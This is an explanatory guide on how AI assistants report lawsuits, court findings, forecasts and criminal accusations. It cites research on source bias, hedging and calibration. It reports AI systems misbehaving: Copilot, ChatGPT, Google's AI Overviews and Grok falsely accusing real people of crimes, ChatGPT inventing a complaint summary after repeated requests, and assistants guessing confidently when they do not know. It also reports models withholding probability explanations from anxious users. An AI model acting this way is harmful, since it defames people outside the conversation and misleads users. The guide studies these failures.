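### Should courts outweigh governments on facts?

There is a good argument that AI assistants should give a court's findings more weight than an official's statements. A court hears both sides, lets each question the other's witnesses and publishes its reasons, and the loser can usually appeal. The official who had declared that protesters broke the downspout admitted how little he knew only because the plaintiffs' lawyers could question him. Reporters can ask a press secretary the same questions, but they can't require an answer under oath.

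The argument has limits. Ellis considered only the evidence before her by 5 November, after a month of hurried litigation, and any judge can misread a witness. A government department may also know far more than a court about matters outside the lawsuit. If a judge mentions drivers' average pay in passing and the national statistics office publishes a different figure, the statistics office is probably right. Although Ellis wrote that it had become hard to believe almost anything the government represented, an assistant shouldn't use that to dismiss what DHS says about an unrelated subject.

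Whether anyone has tested a claim matters more than which institution made it. A finding made after a trial deserves more weight than one made at a preliminary hearing, and both deserve more than an untested statement from either side.

Higher courts sometimes reject a trial court's findings, though US appeals courts normally do so only if a finding is clearly wrong, because the trial judge saw the witnesses. In *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024), a trial court had found that race was the main factor in how the state drew a congressional district. It did not believe the state's mapmaker, who testified that he had used political data. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the finding was clearly wrong. "A trial court found that race was the main factor" is still true after that ruling, but an assistant that had written "The state drew the district by race" would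 have stated a rejected finding as fact.

The Chicago findings ended up in between. The Seventh Circuit complained that Ellis's decision to disbelieve all the government's witnesses had tilted the testimony towards the plaintiffs, and it warned later courts not to adopt her findings without more detailed analysis. But it did not reverse them. It said that the plaintiffs, by dropping the case, had deprived appeals courts of the chance to review that decision. "The appeals court rejected the judge's findings" would therefore be wrong, and so would an answer that leaves out the appeal. A good summary would be:

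In November 2025 a federal judge found the government's account of several clashes in Chicago not credible, in large part because video contradicted it. The Department of Homeland Security stands by its account. In March 2026 an appeals court cancelled the judge's injunction as too broad and said later courts should not simply adopt her findings. It did not decide whether the findings were correct.

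### How language models choose between sources

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) suggested that the signs of credibility people look for have little influence on models. The researchers collected web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, gave a model one passage for each answer, and recorded which one it followed. Adding scientific references to a passage had little effect or made the model less likely to follow it. Adding a line stating that the text was about the question made the model considerably more likely to follow it. The models tested are now obsolete, and they were not generally given web addresses or publication dates. Still, a model with the same tendency would favour a press release headed "Does the delivery law apply to you?" over a court order that never uses those words.

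Later studies did name the sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of contradictory facts about invented people and places, attributed to invented sources. The models generally preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. This ranking is risky when the government is a party to a lawsuit, though it may be a sensible default for a question about someone's date of birth.

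Repetition reversed the models' preference for the government's claim. When the prompt contained the same social media user's claim twice and the government's once, every model favoured the user. When the user's claim appeared only once but was attributed to two users, the models still favoured the government. So they were responding more to repeated text than to the number of people who agreed. In a live case, forty articles quoting the attorney general's word "upheld" could outweigh the one court order that shows otherwise, so an assistant should count those articles as a single source.

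Models also favour some news outlets over others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) had models choose among left, centre and right-leaning articles on 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed the choices, and telling the models not to favour any outlet barely helped. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias in 12 mostly newer models that searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. It compared pairs of results in which the better result met one more of the user's requirements than the other. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the models chose the worse one in 68% of the cases where they chose just one. When the sites were reversed, they chose the worse one in 2% of such cases.

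These preferences might be harmless if models favoured reliable sources, but Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) found little sign that they do in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They asked 13 models a question with a numerical answer, told them that a named news site gave a different figure, and measured how far each model shifted its answer. The shift had a correlation of about 0.03 with the site's reliability, where 1 would be perfect, and 0.07 with its popularity. GPT-5 did no better than the others on reliability. The models could rate the sites moderately well when asked, but they made little use of this knowledge. The result conflicts less with the other studies than it appears to, because those studies had models choose between sources, while this one had them weigh a single outlet against their own answer.

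Models also tend to hide disagreement among their sources. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gave models contradictory passages and asked for short reports. About half of the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's reports were supported by one passage and contradicted by another, and detailed instructions to hedge and attribute lowered that share only from 51.3% to 50.2%. However, the measure suits legal disputes badly because it can penalise the right way to report two untested filings. It can mark down "The association says the figures were secret, and the state says they were public" because each half contradicts one of the passages.

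In a separate test, Liu and colleagues told models about such conflicts and let them answer again. This usually helped, but one model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, it first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. It then changed its answer because several official-looking pages said otherwise.

Specific instructions seem to work better than general ones. In a test by Ashkinaze and colleagues, models took more account of reliability when asked to rate a source before using it, though the correlation reached only 0.09. Song and colleagues weakened the preference for certain sites by supplying missing information about the items. These results suggest having an assistant label each document with its author, its date and whether the author is a party before it writes about a lawsuit.

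### What an assistant cannot open

An AI assistant can only weigh court documents it has access to, and access to US federal filings can cost money. The federal courts' online system, PACER, charges 10 cents a page, with a cap of $3 for most documents but none for hearing transcripts, and waives the bill for anyone who owes $30 or less in a quarter, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. On 1 January 2027 the price will rise to 12 cents and the waiver limit to $40, according to *PACER* (2026) from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Arizona. In a given quarter, 75% of users pay nothing, but a manager whose assistant checked a ten-page docket every day would owe about $90. Judges' opinions are free, the Omaha Daily Record's *Judiciary Doubles Waiver For Access to Court Records* notes, so the parties' filings cost more to read than the judge's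 decisions.

CourtListener, a free archive run by the non-profit Free Law Project, fills part of the gap. LawNext (2026) reports that a connector has given Claude access to the archive's court decisions, federal filings and new-filing alerts since May 2026. In August the archive also became available in a Google product for lawyers, according to Free Law Project's *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise* (2026). Free Law Project (2026) suggests, for example, asking for a case's status and what comes next, though users who don't pay get only limited access.

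Many of the archive's filings come from people who buy them on PACER and automatically share a copy. Famous cases are therefore well covered, but the docket for a small case may be missing its latest entries. An assistant that relies on the archive should say that its information is current as of the date the archive last updated that docket.

Paying a fee does not give the public access to sealed court records. Ellis relied partly on sealed documents and videos, and it was not until January 2026 that she ordered the release of all the sealed material she had received before her opinion. Until a video was public, an assistant could report what the judge said it showed, but neither the assistant nor the user could check her description against the video.

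News reports can also be hard to access. Readers without a subscription can see only the first few paragraphs of Bloomberg Law's *Seventh Circuit Formally Vacates Injunction on ICE Use of Force* (2026), although the court's opinion is free. Many publishers also use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, not to collect theirs. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that, among sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

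Licensing also skews which news outlets AI tools cite. *ChatGPT's top news sources revealed* reports that the BBC was missing from ChatGPT's and Gemini's news sources in research by IPPR, a British think tank. IPPR's *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026) attributes such gaps to AI companies paying some outlets while others block access. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* that, on average, 34% of a tool's news citations went to a single outlet.

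Press releases have none of these barriers because their writers want as many readers as possible. An assistant researching the delivery case may be able to open the attorney general's announcement and the association's reply, but not the declarations or the best newspaper account of the hearing. If so, it should tell the manager something like, "I could read the appeals court's order and both sides' press releases, but not the evidence they filed."

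## Stating uncertainty and answering "who will win?"

After telling the manager which documents it could read, an assistant must still decide how firmly to word each claim. It can use attribution to show who makes a claim, and hedges such as "probably" or "may" to show how sure the speaker is. If it confuses the two, it can misreport a document it has read correctly.

Suppose drivers sue a delivery company over unpaid wages. "The complaint alleges that the company may have underpaid its drivers" is wrong, because the complaint alleges that the company did underpay them. Without "may", the assistant can state the sentence with certainty, since anyone can check the complaint, and without taking a view on the wages. "The company may have underpaid its drivers" is also misleading, because it names no source. Readers will take it as the assistant's own assessment of the evidence, when the assistant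 has only the drivers' account.

A settled fact needs neither attribution nor a hedge. If the docket shows a stay, the assistant should write "The appeals court stayed the order on Thursday" and link to the docket. Adding "reportedly" would make a certain event look doubtful. The assistant's own inference needs a hedge and a reason, but no attribution, because nobody else has said it: "The two sides are probably not close to settling, since both asked for a trial date this week."

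The table gives examples for uncertainty about events, about legal meaning and about the outcome.

| What is uncertain | Weak sentence | Better sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an event took place | "The hearing may or may not have happened." | "The court scheduled a hearing for Tuesday. I can't find a report that it took place." |
| Which side's facts are right | "The pay figures may have been secret." | "The association says the figures were secret, the state says they were public, and no court has ruled on this." |
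| What an order means in law | "The order might apply to you." | "The order protects the association's members. It doesn't mention companies that joined later, as yours did, so a court could read it either way." |
| Who will win | "Anything could happen on appeal." | "The state will probably win the appeal, because the appeals court has already written that its arguments are strong." |

All four weak sentences are true, but the manager can't act on any of them. The better ones limit the doubt to the part that is uncertain and explain why it is uncertain. Only the last of these contains a word like "probably", because the others can describe exactly what is missing.

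### When an answer doubts a verdict

In December 2024, BBC journalists put 100 questions about the news to four AI assistants. One of Gemini's answers ended with the statement that it was "up to each individual to decide whether they believe" that Lucy Letby, a former nurse, is innocent or guilty (Tobitt, 2025, *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*). By then juries had convicted Letby of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others, and the Court of Appeal had refused her permission to appeal. The convictions were at Manchester Crown Court in August 2023 and July 2024 (Scottish Legal News, *Miscarriages of justice body to assess Lucy Letby application*).

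Gemini's closing sentence treated the result of two trials as a matter of personal opinion. It is true in the sense that anyone may doubt a verdict, but readers look for the conclusion at the end of an answer. The BBC found that assistants rarely attribute such short closing remarks to a source, and that the remarks can be misleading or partisan on serious topics. An assistant can avoid the problem by stopping after its last fact.

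Letby's case is still live despite her convictions. In February 2025 her lawyers applied to the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), a public body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The CCRC's announcement, *Lucy Letby application received by Criminal Cases Review Commission*, is a good model for an assistant. It calls her "the former nurse convicted of murdering seven babies" and reports that her barrister, Mark McDonald, says she was wrongly convicted. An assistant can state the convictions without hedging because they are a matter of record, and it only needs to attribute McDonald's claim to him.

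An assistant also has to describe the review accurately. It would be wrong to say "Officials are reconsidering whether Letby is guilty", because the courts decide guilt, as the CCRC's *Chair's statement on Lucy Letby application review* (2026) explains. The commission can refer a case to an appeal court if new evidence or argument creates a "real possibility" that the court will not uphold the conviction. Even after a referral, the convictions would stand until that court ruled.

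In July 2026 the commission directed the Metropolitan Police to look into one aspect of the original investigation, and the police opened a formal investigation in August. Hits Radio's *'One specific aspect' of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* reports that officers are "understood" to be examining an email by a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence at trial. The police have confirmed the investigation but not that detail, so an assistant should attribute the detail to the broadcaster. A summary such as "Police find flaw in Letby evidence" would exaggerate this latest development by presenting an inquiry as a finding.

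An assistant can also exaggerate in the other direction. CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented* (2026) covers a judge's September report that blamed failures at all levels of the hospital. The judge was examining the hospital's conduct, not retrying Letby, so it would be wrong to cite the report as a second finding of guilt.

If a user asks in early December 2026 whether Letby is guilty, a good answer would be:

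> Juries convicted her in 2023 and 2024 of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others, and she is serving 15 whole-life terms. Her lawyer says the convictions are wrong, and the Criminal Cases Review Commission is reviewing them. It can send the case back to an appeal court but can't overturn the verdicts itself.

The further a challenge to a conviction has progressed, the more space it deserves. A convicted person's statement that the jury was wrong may need only a clause, while an official review needs a sentence or two. If an appeal court has quashed the conviction, the answer should start with that ruling, as it should for Peter Sullivan, whose conviction was quashed after 38 years.

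### When an answer sounds too sure

The EBU and BBC study of October 2025 found that assistants more often erred the other way. They declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's earlier test. The study also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that chatbots went from declining 31% of questions to declining none in the year to August 2025. NewsGuard partly blamed this change for a rise in false answers.

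The assistants refuse fewer questions, but they don't seem to have become better at admitting ignorance. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini, like the other assistants, tried to fill the gap with explanation instead of simply saying "we don't know". Asked whether President Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT replied in its own voice that he was "not only starting a trade war" but had already escalated it. Georgia's public broadcaster noted that polished summaries with a confident tone create an illusion of reliability. These are journalists' observations, and the study didn't measure how often a confident tone accompanied a wrong answer. But a confident tone can clearly mislead readers about a lawsuit. "The court has made clear that the law cannot stand" reads like expert analysis, and a manager can't tell that the assistant based it on a temporary order.

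How developers train and test models may partly explain this. The study cites OpenAI research by Kalai and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which compares a model to a student taking an exam. If a blank answer and a wrong answer both score zero, the student should always guess. Most tests of language models work this way, so developers who train models to do well on them reward guessing. The researchers propose changing the scoring so that it no longer penalises a model for admitting uncertainty.

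Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm calculates how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Leading models differ widely on this measure.

A low rate doesn't show that a model knows more, since a model that declined every question would score zero. The test also doesn't measure how an assistant behaves when it can look up a docket. Still, the wide spread between models shows that frequent guessing is avoidable. For someone asking about an obscure local lawsuit, where a search may find nothing, a model that guesses less is the safer choice.

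### Do a model's hedges match its confidence?

An assistant's "probably" is useful only if the assistant would use firmer wording when it was surer. Researchers test this by asking a model the same question many times. If the model answers 12 times out of 20 that the delivery law is in force and 8 times that it isn't, it is unsure, and stating either version flatly misleads the reader about how sure it is. Researchers call a hedge faithful if it matches the level of agreement among the answers.

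*MetaFaith* (2025) compared many models in this way and found that they largely failed to match their wording to their uncertainty. Standard instructions to express doubt helped only slightly, but prompts based on how people reflect on their own thinking improved the match by up to 61%. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews related findings. In one study, models used few hedges because they put being decisive and helpful ahead of expressing uncertainty. In a 2023 study, models gave an average confidence of 94% whether or not their explanations were good. The review warns that most such studies look at one behaviour at a time, often in only a few models.

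Further training may help. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) took a model's own answers, added hedges that matched how often the answers agreed, and trained the model on the result. It chose the hedges using Vogel and colleagues' 2022 meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite".

Even a perfectly faithful hedge would not protect the manager from an outdated answer. A model whose training data ends before the stay might answer 20 times out of 20 that the law is blocked. By this measure, it should then use no hedge, although the answer is wrong. Because a model's answers can be consistent and still out of date, the assistant should base its confidence about a live case on the date and quality of its evidence.

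Readers also differ widely in how they interpret hedges, and averages like those in the meta-analysis hide these differences. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent recalled an official estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

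The word "likely" is also ambiguous in court rulings. A judge who grants a preliminary injunction finds that the plaintiff is likely to succeed. In *Reilly v. City of Harrisburg* (2017), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this requires a chance significantly better than negligible, but not necessarily above 50%. Most readers will assume "likely" means above 50%. An assistant should quote the word and attribute it to the judge, rather than turn it into a number the judge didn't give, such as "70%". When the assistant makes its own forecast, it can remove the ambiguity by adding a number, as in "The state will probably win the appeal (roughly a 65% chance)."

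### Calibration and the Brier score

A single result can't show whether a forecast giving the state a 65% chance of winning was good. If the state loses, the forecaster may have misjudged the odds, or the less likely result may simply have happened. Many forecasts together can show whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated chances imply. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should occur.

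The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how good a set of forecasts is. Each forecast is a probability between 0 and 1, and each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

Suppose an assistant gives the trial court's ruling a 70% chance of surviving in each of ten appeals, and seven rulings survive. The gap is 0.3 for the seven rulings that survived and 0.7 for the three that didn't. The squares are 0.09 and 0.49, so the score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) ÷ 10 = 0.21. The table compares this score with those of other forecasts for the same ten appeals.

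| Forecast each time | Squared gap if the ruling survives | Squared gap if it doesn't | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If the predicted side wins seven cases out of ten, the calibrated forecast of 70% scores best. The penalty for slight overconfidence is small, but it grows quickly. An assistant that always says 90% scores no better than one that always says 50%, and one that always says 100% scores the worst of these, even though its prediction is usually right.

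Calibration alone shows little skill, because anyone who knows the average can achieve it by repeating that figure for every case. The Brier score, where lower is better, also measures how well a forecaster tells cases apart. If fourteen of twenty rulings survive appeal, a forecaster who says 70% each time scores 0.21. Another gives 90% to ten of the appeals, where nine rulings survive, and 50% to the other ten, where five do. Both are calibrated, but the second scores 0.17 and is much more useful to a client who wants to know which kind of case they have.

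Evaluators can score verbal forecasts too if they first turn the words into numbers. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected hedging expressions, had people rate the confidence each conveys, and built a small tool that converts a hedge into a score. An evaluator could use such a tool to check whether the events an assistant called "likely" happened more often than those it called "possible".

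### Base rates, and why famous cases break them

"What are my odds?" is one of the first questions clients ask about an appeal to the Texas Supreme Court, according to The Texas Lawbook. The base rate, which is how often similar cases end in a given way, is an obvious place to start, but it varies enormously between courts.

| Court and type of case | Share reversed | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Federal appeals courts, all appeals | 7.9% | Year to September 2025 |
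| Federal appeals courts, criminal | 7.5% | Year to September 2025 |
| Federal appeals courts, private civil cases except prisoners' | 11.5% | Year to September 2025 |
| Texas Supreme Court, argued cases | 72.3% | 2024–25 term |
| US Supreme Court | 74.6% | October 2024 term |

The federal appeals figures are official figures from U.S. Courts. The US Supreme Court figures come from Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates (2007 Present)*, which gives an average reversal rate of 71.4% since 2007.

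The Supreme Court's high reversal rate doesn't mean that most lower-court rulings are wrong. Losing parties generally have a right to appeal to a federal appeals court, so those courts hear many weak appeals. The Supreme Court chooses most of its cases, with at least four votes needed to accept one, and the justices have less reason to take a case if they think the ruling is correct. They issued final decisions in only 68 argued cases in each of the 2023 and 2024 terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), while the appeals courts in the official table decided more than 24,000 cases on the merits in a year. If the manager's association has only asked the Supreme Court to hear its case, it would be a serious mistake to tell the manager that the association has a 75% chance of winning.

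A case's odds can therefore change suddenly when it reaches a new stage. The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which is reviewing Letby's convictions, received 1,841 applications in 2025/26 and referred 45 cases to appeal courts, according to its *Record number of applications to the Criminal Cases Review Commission* (2026). From 1997 to November 2021, it completed 27,426 cases and referred 772, or 2.8%, according to its *Facts and figures*. The courts had heard 763 of those referred cases and allowed 534 appeals, or 70%. An accurate answer about an applicant's chances has to begin with whether the commission has referred the case.

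Neither number measures Letby's chances. The total for completed cases includes many applications that were never eligible. Hers comes with several sets of expert reports and has led to a police investigation, which is presumably not true of most applications. For both reasons 2.8% looks too low, but no table shows by how much. An assistant should give the rate as background, explain how her case differs and avoid presenting the resulting estimate as a calculation.

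Even the official statistics need care:

- "Affirmed" includes appeals in which the court affirmed one part of a ruling and reversed another, so 7.9% understates how often an appeal changes something.
- The rate covers only the 60% of appeals that ended in a decision on the merits.
- Rates for small groups swing widely. In non-prisoner civil cases involving the US government, the Fifth Circuit reversed 19.2% of the time and the Tenth Circuit 1.9%.
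- One event can distort a year. The D.C. Circuit reversed in 86.9% of its criminal appeals, 153 out of 176. U.S. Courts gives no reason, but the likely cause is President Trump's pardon in January 2025 of people convicted over the attack on the Capitol, many of whom had appeals pending. An assistant that gave a fraud defendant in Washington an 87% chance would be badly wrong.

Famous cases are also unusual because of how they are selected. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that when both sides can see who will win, they usually settle, so the cases that reach a judgment are disproportionately close ones. The argument works best for disputes about money, because governments and campaign groups often keep fighting for political reasons even when they expect to lose. Reporters also pick cases with novel legal questions, powerful parties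 or surprising rulings, which the average appeal lacks.

The tariff litigation shows that a base rate is of limited use in predicting a single case. When the Supreme Court agreed to hear the two cases in September 2025, its average reversal rate implied a 71% chance that it would overturn the ruling against the government in *V.O.S. Selections*. The government lost. One loss doesn't refute a 71% forecast, but a lawyer who had studied the wording of the 1977 emergency law had better evidence than the average of more than a thousand cases, nearly all about other laws.

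### How well can anyone forecast a court?

Statistical models have done fairly well at predicting US Supreme Court decisions. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared a simple model with legal experts on the cases of the term that began in October 2002. The model used six facts about each case, such as which appeals court it came from and whether the ruling below was liberal or conservative. It ignored the legal arguments but predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 59% for the experts.

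Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) built a more general model and tested it on nearly two centuries of the Court's decisions, using only information available before each one. It predicted 70.2% of the outcomes correctly. Predicting a reversal every time since 2007 would have been right 71.4% of the time, although the comparison is rough because the Court reversed less often in earlier periods. Over the last hundred years of data, the model beat its simple baseline by nearly five percentage points. That improvement is real, but small for a user asking about a single case.

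Claims that software can predict court decisions with high accuracy deserve suspicion. *Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) surveyed more than 150 papers and concluded that only about 7% really predicted decisions. Many of the others gave the software text from the finished judgment, which a user asking about a live case can't supply. Judges write the summary of facts knowing the result, so the summary can give the result away.

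Language models are harder to test because they may have read about the outcome during training, so only cases decided after a model's cutoff provide a fair test. In 2024 Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues before the Supreme Court, gave Claude 3 Opus the briefs in 37 of that term's cases and asked how each should be decided, rather than how the justices would vote. It reached the same result as the justices in 27, or 73%. That is impressive as legal analysis, but again it is about what someone would score in an average term by always predicting a reversal. The model is several generations old, and current ones may well do better.

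These results measure how often forecasters picked the correct outcome, so they don't show whether outcomes a forecaster calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. They also come mostly from the Supreme Court, whose nine members have long voting records. The manager's appeal will go to three judges, who may not have been named yet, so a forecast of their decision would be based on much less evidence.

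### A number, the considerations or neither

Some people think an assistant should give a probability when a user asks for one. Whether the manager should spend money now on a system for publishing pay figures depends on how likely the state is to win. Lawyers answer such questions from clients every day. A number is clearer than "a serious possibility", and someone can check it later. If an assistant only lists arguments for each side, the user has to estimate the odds, which is the hardest step, and is the person least able to do it.

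The main objection is that nobody has shown that assistants' forecasts of ordinary lawsuits are calibrated. A figure such as 65% looks like a measurement even if the model had little basis for it. People also repeat numbers without the reasons behind them. If one assistant gives thousands of people the same figure, it could influence settlement talks or public expectations.

Giving the considerations without a forecast avoids false precision and lets the user check each point. "The appeals court granted a stay, but the trial judge found the association's evidence stronger" is useful even to someone who would weigh the two differently. However, the choice of points can imply a forecast. An assistant that lists four arguments for the state and one for the association has implicitly predicted that the state will win, without taking responsibility for that prediction.

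It makes sense to decline to forecast when the assistant can't establish what stage the case has reached, because a court may already have answered the question. It also makes sense to withhold a probability that a defendant committed a crime. A forecast that a jury will convict is different, but readers easily mistake it for an opinion about guilt. In most other cases, a flat refusal helps nobody. Anthropic's constitution for Claude criticises deliberately vague answers, and a user who gets one may ask a less careful source.

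Assistants may also refuse the people who most need an answer. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes a 2025 finding that models were less likely to explain probabilities in more severe situations or when the user sounded anxious. A frightened person facing eviction would then learn less about the odds than a calm investor asking about a merger.

On balance, an assistant should start with the considerations that affect the outcome, then add a rough probability range if the user wants one and there is some relevant evidence. It should identify that evidence and say what would change the estimate. A range such as "60 to 70%" is better than "64%" because the evidence can't support that much precision. If the assistant has no basis for choosing between 30% and 70%, it should say that the result is hard to call and explain why.

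Before forecasting anything, the assistant also has to work out which result the user is asking about. "Who will win?" could refer to the appeal over Monday's order or to the whole lawsuit over the delivery law. Suppose the appeals court wrote, when it granted Thursday's stay, that the state was likely to win the appeal. A good answer to the manager would be:

> I think the state is more likely to win the appeal over Monday's order, perhaps a 60 to 70% chance. The appeals court also said the state was more likely to win when it granted the stay, though courts sometimes grant a stay and later rule the other way. That range is my judgement, not a calculation. I wouldn't put a number on the lawsuit as a whole, because the court hasn't yet heard the evidence on whether the pay figures are trade secrets. The state can enforce the law in the meantime, so I'd plan to comply now, whoever you expect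 to win.

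## Writing about people and companies accused of wrongdoing

A false accusation harms someone outside the conversation, who may never see the answer and so never get to correct it, whereas a bad forecast about the delivery law mostly harms the manager who asked for it.

Suppose prosecutors charge Daniel Reed, who used to run the delivery company's payroll, with stealing drivers' tips. A driver asks an assistant, "Did Daniel Reed steal our tips?" Before answering, the assistant should:

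1. Confirm that every source is about the same Daniel Reed, by matching his age, town or employer.
2. Establish what stage the case against him has reached.
3. Name whoever makes the accusation.
4. Give his response, or say that it found none.
5. Look for the outcome and report it as prominently as the charge.
6. Leave out his name if it adds nothing or the law forbids it.

The table shows how the wording changes with the stage.

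| What has happened | Accurate wording | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Police suspect him | "Police say they are investigating a former payroll manager." | "Police have identified the thief." |
| Police have arrested him | "Police arrested Reed on Monday on suspicion of theft." | "Police caught the man who took the tips." |
| Prosecutors have charged him | "Prosecutors have charged Reed with theft." | "Reed stole $40,000 in tips, prosecutors revealed." |
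| A grand jury has indicted him | "A grand jury has indicted Reed, which is a formal accusation." | "A grand jury found that Reed stole the tips." |
| A jury has convicted him | "A jury convicted Reed of theft in May." | "Reed allegedly stole the tips." |
| A jury has acquitted him | "A jury acquitted Reed of theft in May." | "Reed once faced trial for theft." |
| Prosecutors have dropped the case | "Prosecutors dropped the charge against Reed in May." | "Reed avoided a conviction." |

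"Alleged" is a weak substitute for naming the accuser. "The alleged thief" doesn't tell the driver whether the accusation comes from a prosecutor or a former colleague with a grudge. If Reed agrees that the tips are missing, only the claim that he took them needs attribution. A good answer would be:

> Prosecutors say Reed did, and they charged him with theft on Tuesday. He denies it, and no court has decided the case. I checked the docket this morning, and the next hearing is on 14 January.

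A civil court can find a company liable for underpaying its drivers, but "guilty" applies only to criminal cases. A regulator that opens an investigation has not yet accused the company of anything.

### How AI systems accused the wrong people

Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, spent decades reporting on trials in and around Tübingen. When asked about him in 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and a man who cheated widows. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, these descriptions belonged to defendants he had written about. Copilot also gave his address and phone number and offered directions to his home. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that Bernklau suspects his years of court reporting caused the error, which is plausible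 because his name appeared beside the crimes in many articles. Judges, lawyers and witnesses face the same risk, which an assistant can reduce by checking each person's role in the case.

ChatGPT told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been accused of a crime, that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. The Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint for him, noting that the story included his real home town and the right number of sons. A neighbour could easily have taken those details as confirmation. Nobody has established where the story came from, but the model probably generated it because it lacked information about him. noyb accepts that web search, which ChatGPT gained later, may make a repeat less likely. If an assistant finds no reliable information about an unknown private person, saying so is a complete answer.

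In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) reports that after several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented a summary in which the complaint accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. The real complaint had nothing to do with Walters. An assistant that can't read a filing should say so, however often the user repeats the request.

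Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, wrongly said that the government had sued Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. Sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they had read that the company had settled a suit by the state's attorney general. Wolf River's complaint alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The complaint also describes a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the information was false. The attorney general had sued several solar lenders in 2024, so Google's system may have mixed up companies in the same industry, but no court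 has made a finding on this.

In October 2023 Microsoft's news site MSN carried a story headed "Prominent Irish broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct", with a picture of Dave Fanning, an Irish DJ who was not the man on trial. A site called BNN Breaking had used an AI chatbot to paraphrase another outlet's article, which didn't name the accused. The New York Times' *The life, death and rebirth of an AI-generated news outlet* (2024) suggests that the software then matched the words "prominent Irish broadcaster" to a picture of one. The newspaper attributes the missing name to a court order, while The Irish Times' *RTÉ's Dave Fanning initiates defamation case* (2024) says the man can't legally be named because he was acquitted. In both accounts the name was missing for a legal reason, but the software added a picture that identified someone anyway.

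People make this mistake too. The *Daily Mail* printed a photo of the British businessman Dale Vince beside a headline about a different man, a "'sex pest' donor". Vince won damages in July 2026 after a three-year dispute, according to *Dale Vince wins damages on appeal over 'unfair' Daily Mail headline juxtaposition* (Tobitt, 2026).

### The killing of Charlie Kirk

When a crime has just happened, even a careful search may find only wrong names. On 10 September 2025, someone shot and killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, at Utah Valley University. That evening the FBI's director, Kash Patel, announced that "the subject" was in custody. Less than two hours later he wrote that the authorities had released the person after questioning. An assistant that relied on the first announcement could have cited the FBI's director for the false conclusion that the shooter was in custody.

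The authorities announced Tyler Robinson's arrest in the killing of Charlie Kirk on 12 September. CBS News found ten posts from before the announcement in which Grok misidentified the suspect. Grok later posted that it had been wrong, but by then the wrong man's name and face were circulating on X. Google's AI Overview wrongly identified the last person to ask Kirk a question, a student who had come to debate, as the person the FBI was looking for. CBS also found a dozen posts from the day after the killing in which Grok described Kirk as alive.

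Grok also produced "enhanced" versions of the FBI's photographs of the suspect. A Utah sheriff's office reposted one before warning that AI seemed to have altered it. An assistant shouldn't sharpen photographs of suspects, because the software adds details that weren't in the original and can make an innocent person look like the suspect.

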